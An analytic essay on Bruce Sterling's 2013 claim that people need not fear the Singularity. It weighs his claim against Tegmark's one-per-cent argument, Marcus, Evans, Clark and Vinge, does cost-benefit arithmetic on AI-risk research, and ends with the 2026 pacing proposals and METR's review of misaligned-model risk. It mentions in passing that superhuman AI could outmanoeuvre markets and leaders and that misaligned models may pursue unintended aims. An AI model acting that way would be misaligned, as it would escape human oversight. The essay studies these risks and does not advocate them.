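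Spending on products and spending on superintelligence are hard to separate because the same data centres serve both. At the beginning of 2026, Amazon expected capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent company Alphabet expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta expected $115 billion to $135 billion. Google's capital spending was about $3.3 billion in 2012, the year it hired Kurzweil.

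The evidence about governments is thinner. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House described a race for global dominance in AI and set out to win it. A government can join such a race for the competitive advantage that Vinge described, even if it doesn't want a superintelligence or a Singularity.

Sterling himself has drawn attention to a possible Chinese exception to his 2013 claim that no major power group was interested in superhuman AI. *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2026), the latest of the two writers' January conversations on the online community The WELL, discusses a 91-page document from a forum of scientists, university presidents and financiers in Tengchong, in south-western China. The document lists ten "visions" for 2049, with artificial superintelligence first, ahead of household robots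 and flying cars. Sterling did not think it was a joke, propaganda or hype. "I think it's a manifesto," he wrote. Another participant in the discussion could not find the document and doubted the attendance figures. The forum is not a government, but its members have money and influence.

### Investors' doubts

The financial markets have given Sterling's premise some support. By November 2025 lenders were growing nervous about the cost of building data centres. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025), from an engineers' professional society, relayed an estimate that data centres would need about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years, plus money from every other part of the credit market. Oracle had issued $18 billion in bonds and taken out a $38 billion private loan, and the price of insuring its debt against default more than doubled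 in about two months. The price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, also jumped as its shares slid. BCA, an investment research firm, warned that the recession after an AI bust could be worse than the one in 2001.

None of this shows that companies lack a motive. A company that loses money on AI today still has a reason to continue if it expects to earn more later, and investors can decide that it has overpaid for AI without thinking AI is worthless. Many British investors lost their savings in railway shares in the 1840s, but the country kept the railways. *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated systems, similarly argues that data centres would keep running even if the bubble burst. It notes that technology companies are building AI into their products and governments are promoting it in administration and schools.

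Running existing data centres is much cheaper than building larger ones, though. A long slump would first hurt the companies that have to borrow for each new generation of models, and if those models did not pay for themselves quickly, progress could stall for lack of money. Sterling's premise could then hold in a weaker form, in which many people want the next generation of models but nobody can pay for it. Military rivalry makes this less likely, because governments do not need a commercial return on defence spending.

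### Sterling's view since 2023

Ten years after the Edge essay, when chatbots had become popular, Sterling returned to AI in *It's Here!* (Sterling, 2023), an essay for *Newsweek*. He called the excitement a Mardi Gras, the carnival before the fasting of Lent, and expected "penance and remorse" to follow. His view of the money had also developed since 2013. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, he wrote that even the most far-fetched speculation can pay off "if the rumor-boosters cash out early enough". He was writing about technology manias in general, but went on to liken the AI craze to them. On this view, people can profit from hype without ever making a useful product.

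That is hard to reconcile with the 2013 essay's premise. If promoters can profit from the promise of superhuman AI, then the promise has a business model, at least until buyers lose faith. Sterling also described volunteers building AI in public at "fantastic speed", and called the spectacle wonderful if you were not "morally and legally responsible for the outcome". He was mocking them, but his description is close to Drum's picture of a Singularity that no one plans, because nobody is responsible for what the volunteers build.

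In *State of the World 2025* (Sterling and Lebkowsky 2025), Sterling discussed "slop", the mass of worthless text and images that people generate with AI. He called it "a business practice" and did not think it was inherent in the technology, pointing out that Hassabis had not won a Nobel Prize for it. He had made the same argument about Siri, that to understand a machine one should look at who profits from it.

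By January 2026 Sterling had changed his mind about what AI could do. He told his and Lebkowsky's readers that he "didn't anticipate at all" a world full of "people-like" programs that could hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes, and perhaps walk around and grip things. In 2015 his evidence for unbundling had been that the machines that talked could not grip. He still called the new systems "statistical-parrot entities" and thought the trend felt like "a collective hallucination". That month he also put online *Robot in Roses*, a story about a robot artist in 2187, in which a scientist calls artificial intelligence "an old and malignant idea". He noted that the story had been avant-garde when he wrote it, but that technical developments were making it "a cultural relic" (Sterling, 2017).

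He remained sceptical of the larger claims. Professionals whose judgement he respected were telling him that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gave them "godlike powers". He replied, in his discussion with Lebkowsky, that he did not believe it was godlike but was ready to believe it was like a drug. He had made the same comparison with LSD in 2004. He also did not withdraw his verdict on the Singularity in these posts. He argued that Americans' appetite for speculating about science had moved into the stock market and become "megacorporate sci-fi as grift", with companies selling people a Mars colony when the real business was satellites.

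Some of the talk of superintelligence may well be a story told to keep share prices up, and a sceptic could likewise dismiss all of it. But a company that raises money with a story it does not believe can still spend the money on chips and researchers, and its backers' beliefs do not affect how well a better model works.

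## Whether to worry: Sterling beside other Edge contributors

Even if Sterling was right about everything he observed in January 2013, people could still have had good reason to worry about what might happen later. How much worry is sensible depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. Most homeowners never have a serious fire, yet they buy insurance. Justifying "Be not afraid" therefore requires a claim about the decades ahead, and several other people who answered the same Edge question made one.

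### Tegmark's one per cent

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about the complacency that Sterling recommended. His argument, in Edge's *Life As We Know It*, has five steps:

1. Superhuman AI is possible. A brain is a collection of particles obeying the laws of physics, and no law forbids arranging particles so that they compute better than a brain does.
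2. Its effects would be explosive, for the reason Good and Vinge gave. Whoever or whatever controlled such machines would outsmart the financial markets, out-invent human researchers and out-manipulate human leaders.
3. Experts disagree about the timing. Many were sceptical that it would come soon, while others, such as Kurzweil, predicted it by 2030.
4. The result could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to life. It might solve most human problems, even mortality, or destroy everything people care about.
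5. So if there is "even a 1% chance" of a singularity in our lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the question and deciding what to do.

Sterling does not dispute the first step, but he and Tegmark interpret self-driving cars differently. Sterling attributed them to Google's "weird fondness" for them, while Tegmark listed them with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as examples of machines beginning to beat people.

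Tegmark did not think more intelligent successors would necessarily be a disaster. He wrote that parents may be proud of a child who outdoes them, but not if the child is a brilliant mass murderer. He thought much would depend on whether future machines kept humanity's most cherished goals, and on whether the change was gradual or abrupt.

### Why people might neglect the risk

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had dismissed Sterling's optimism, also thought people worried too little. Marcus (2013), in *Unknown Unknowns*, blamed four habits of mind:

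- Vivid information moves people more than abstract information, even when the abstract information should count for more.
- People discount the future, and will take one dollar now over two dollars in a year.
- They dwell on their most immediate problems.
- They tend to believe in a just world, where nature puts itself right.

Marcus's example was climate change. The geochemist Wallace Broecker warned of pronounced global warming in 1975, and people ignored him for decades, partly because they assumed nature would correct itself. Marcus thought a feature film had later done far more than Broecker's article to win public attention.

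These habits explain how people could neglect a real danger, but they can't show that a danger is real. The first may work against Marcus, because films about murderous robots are vivid warnings. The argument that people neglect dangers is stronger when the danger has no date. Marcus (2013), in *What We Should Fear?*, his *New Yorker* article of 15 January about the answers, quoted another Edge contributor, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson. She recalled that knowledgeable people had expected the Shah of Iran's regime to fall eventually but did nothing, because the event had no date. Many people did prepare for the Y2K computer bug, which had a date. A reader of Sterling's essay can easily make the same mistake and take "not soon" to mean "never".

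Marcus wanted more research on biotechnology, nanotechnology and machines more intelligent than people, all of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named as possible causes of human extinction. He thought all three would probably do more good than harm in the long run. The table compares his spending figures with Tegmark's proposal, using a 2012 American GDP of $16.2 trillion.

| Yearly US spending | Amount | Share of GDP |
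|---|---|---|
| Research on climate change (Marcus) | more than $2.5 billion | about 0.015% |
| Research on the risks of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together (Marcus) | less than about $25 million | about 0.00015% |
| Research on the singularity (Tegmark's proposal) | $162 billion | 1% |

Tegmark's figure is about 6,500 times Marcus's estimate for all three technologies. If spending should match probability, as Tegmark's rule suggests, $25 million would be the right amount for a risk of about 1 in 650,000.

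Marcus called his estimate an "informal reckoning", and it looks too low. The federal nanotechnology programme was spending around $100 million a year on health and environmental safety, so he must have counted only research on catastrophes. Tegmark also estimated roughly that humanity devotes less than a millionth of its resources to protecting the planet from dangers such as asteroids and overheating. A millionth of world output was a little over $70 million, and American climate research alone cost more than thirty times that. Even so, better estimates would hardly narrow the wide gap between what the United States spent on AI risk and what Tegmark proposed.

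### How close to zero the chance must be

"Be not afraid" is good advice about research spending only if the chance of a catastrophe is so small that even a cheap precaution is a waste. A rough calculation shows how small. Suppose a catastrophe would cost fifty years of American output at the 2012 level, or $810 trillion, which leaves out economic growth, the rest of the world and everyone born later. Suppose also that spending $100 million a year on research for those fifty years, or $5 billion in total, would remove a tenth of whatever danger there is.

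If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the research lowers it to 0.9%. That reduction is worth 0.1% of $810 trillion, or $810 billion, and the research costs $5 billion. The research would still break even if the chance of catastrophe were about 1 in 16,000.

Martian tripods aren't worth worrying about, because there are no Martians. Sterling's evidence doesn't rule out the Singularity in the same way. He argues that in 2013 hardware progress was steady, no machine was self-aware and the Singularity had no business model. That might persuade someone that nothing would happen for ten or twenty years, but Tegmark was talking about a lifetime, and an American aged twenty in 2013 could expect to live into the 2070s. To dismiss the worry, Sterling would have needed to show that superhuman AI is impossible, or that people with money would see no reason to build it for another sixty years.

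The weakest number in this calculation is the tenth, because nobody in 2013 knew how much research would reduce the danger. If research would not reduce the danger at all, no sum was worth spending on it, however high the probability.

### Problems with Tegmark's rule

Tegmark doesn't derive his 1%. He offers it as a condition and relies on the disagreement among experts to make it look modest. This is partly fair, because anyone who puts the chance below 1% has to be more than 99% sure that every forecaster who expects a singularity within a lifetime is wrong. But confident forecasters have predicted many things that never happened, and AI enthusiasts already had a poor record when Vinge wrote in 1993. The 1% also includes singularities that turn out wonderfully, which Tegmark thought possible. If half of all singularities would end badly, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, still about eighty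 times the break-even point above.

The step from 1% probability to 1% of GDP is harder to defend. Spending 1% of output every year for fifty years costs half a year's output, or $8.1 trillion. The expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $810 trillion is also $8.1 trillion, so on these figures Tegmark's programme breaks even only if it removes the danger completely. Someone who counts future generations will put the loss much higher, and the programme may then look cheap. But there is still no reason for the two percentages to be equal, because the right amount to spend depends on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk.

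Tegmark had a strong case for spending a good deal more than the country did in 2013, but a poor case for spending $162 billion. The last of those dollars would have bought very little. At $200,000 each, the full amount would have paid for about 800,000 researchers, in a field where very few people knew what to work on. It was also more than the roughly $140 billion the federal government spent that year on all research and development.

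The philosopher Dylan Evans later attacked this kind of argument as a whole. His own answer in 2013 was about democracy, which he feared people might never get beyond. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) granted that superintelligent machines posed some danger but thought other risks were more pressing and more probable. He compared the case for spending money on the danger to "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double the money the next day. Pascal refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, some reward is large enough to make the bet worth taking on paper, and he eventually hands over his wallet. Evans thought people who worried about AI played the same trick with billions of imaginary future people.

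Evans's objection works against arguments that use an enormous prize to make up for a minute probability, but a 1% chance is not minute. People routinely insure against house fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and the calculation above includes no future people. Evans also asked who benefits, and said the argument gave some of its promoters "a lucrative income stream". Sterling asks much the same question about technology companies. A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it carefully, but the claim may still be true.

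Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for signals from extraterrestrials, considered another precaution of this kind in his Edge answer. Some researchers wanted to ban powerful broadcasts to the stars in case they attracted hostile aliens. Shostak replied that it was too late, because radio and radar signals had been leaking into space since the Second World War, and that real silence would mean switching off airport radar and city lights forever. He thought the precaution would be worse than the danger. His answer is a better model for a sceptic than Sterling's essay, because it weighs what the precaution would require against what it would achieve. This reasoning is a weak objection to Tegmark, who asked only for research, but it would be a stronger one to anyone who wanted to stop AI development.

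### Other grounds for calm

Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind, agreed with Sterling that nobody needed to fear superintelligent machines "anytime soon", but for different reasons. Clark (2013) argued in *Super-A.I.s Won't Rule The World (Unless They Get Culture First)* that human intelligence depends not only on a powerful brain but also on schooling, structured play, art and science, which people have developed over many generations to suit the way human minds learn. Each generation grows up with these practices and improves them. A machine would need a similar sequence of practices, fitted to its own biases and abilities, before it could understand the world well enough even to form the goal of dominating humankind, and Clark saw no such sequence in 2013.

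Clark's claim is about what machines need in order to learn, whereas Sterling's is mostly about what investors want. Clark's is easier to test, and he stated it more cautiously, saying only that the necessary ladder was missing "for the moment". He had also noticed deep learning, the use of large neural networks, which Sterling did not mention. Even so, Clark seems to have overestimated the obstacle. Language models learned a great deal from the written record of human culture, which people had produced for each other, not for machines. Clark could answer that developers now provide a staged education, which may count as culture and took about a decade to build. A model first reads ordinary text, then imitates worked examples, then practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

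Vinge himself (2013), in *MADness*, ranked threats by multiplying their likelihood and destructiveness, and put war between great nations first, not the Singularity. He was especially worried about war under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, in which automated systems would have to act faster than any person could respond. He thought the world had survived the twentieth century more by luck than by wisdom. He recommended studying how unintended wars begin, especially the First World War, and resisting anyone who called the doctrine safe.

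Sterling could point out that even Vinge worried more about nuclear war than about the Singularity. But a threat that ranks second can still be serious, and Vinge gave no sign of withdrawing his forecast. He wrote that if humanity avoided blowing itself up, it would have time to create things whose "upside is (worrisomely!) beyond imagination", which sounds very like the Singularity. Vinge's ranking is also a useful correction to Tegmark, because nuclear weapons already existed and money spent on one danger is not available for another.

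Michael Vassar, a co-founder of the medical research company MetaMed, wrote in his Edge answer that the smartest people generally seemed to think machine intelligence was the thing to worry about. "They may be right," he added, but he worried instead about how few smart people were fighting back against any danger at all. His remark is weak evidence of what smart people in general believed, because he had recently been president of the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the risks of superhuman AI, and so knew an unusual number of people who held that view.

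### How readers took it

Most of the press attention in January 2013 went to the collection as a whole. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found perhaps a little too much science fiction in it and too little politics, in an extract that Edge (2013) reprinted. Sterling's answer was popular with bloggers, partly because it was short enough to quote almost in full. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted it on his blog, where it set off a heated discussion, according to Dvorsky's article, which Edge picked up. The Dish's *Have No Fear Of Killer Robots* quoted it under the words "Leave it at the cinema", then moved on to Francis Fukuyama's idea of a "soft singularity", in which people choose their own states of mind with drugs such as Prozac.

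A columnist and self-described "perennial skeptic" of superhuman AI quoted Sterling as an ally in Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*. The headline is evidently a joke about Tegmark's proposal, though $400 billion doesn't match one per cent of GDP, which was $162 billion for the United States and more than $700 billion for the world. Dvorsky reported that Marcus disagreed with Sterling.

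In 2014 Harper Perennial published the Edge answers as a book of about 500 pages, *What Should We Be Worried About? Real Scenarios That Keep Scientists Up at Night*. A library catalogue lists Tegmark's essay, retitled "Will there be a singularity within our lifetime?", directly before Sterling's. Anyone reading the two in order would see Tegmark's proposal to spend 1% of GDP just before Sterling's assurance that there was nothing to study.

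### The worry in 2026

By 2026 many of the people asking for precautions worked at the companies building AI. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

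In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the leading laboratories. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site, and the government could block dangerous training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Tegmark had asked for money, but these proposals would also require delay, so Shostak's question about the drawbacks of the cure applies to them more directly. A wait of two or three months is a small sacrifice if it gives testers time to find a serious fault, but it is wasted if they don't know what to look for. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different objection. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit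 itself. His suspicion is reasonable, because compliance costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. But like Evans's complaint about income streams, it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

METR examined part of that question in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. Sterling's reassurance in 2013 also depended on what machines could not yet do, and anyone who relies on such limits has to check them again with each stronger model. METR was not confident that the methods in Anthropic's risk report would detect a higher risk, and called the report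 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
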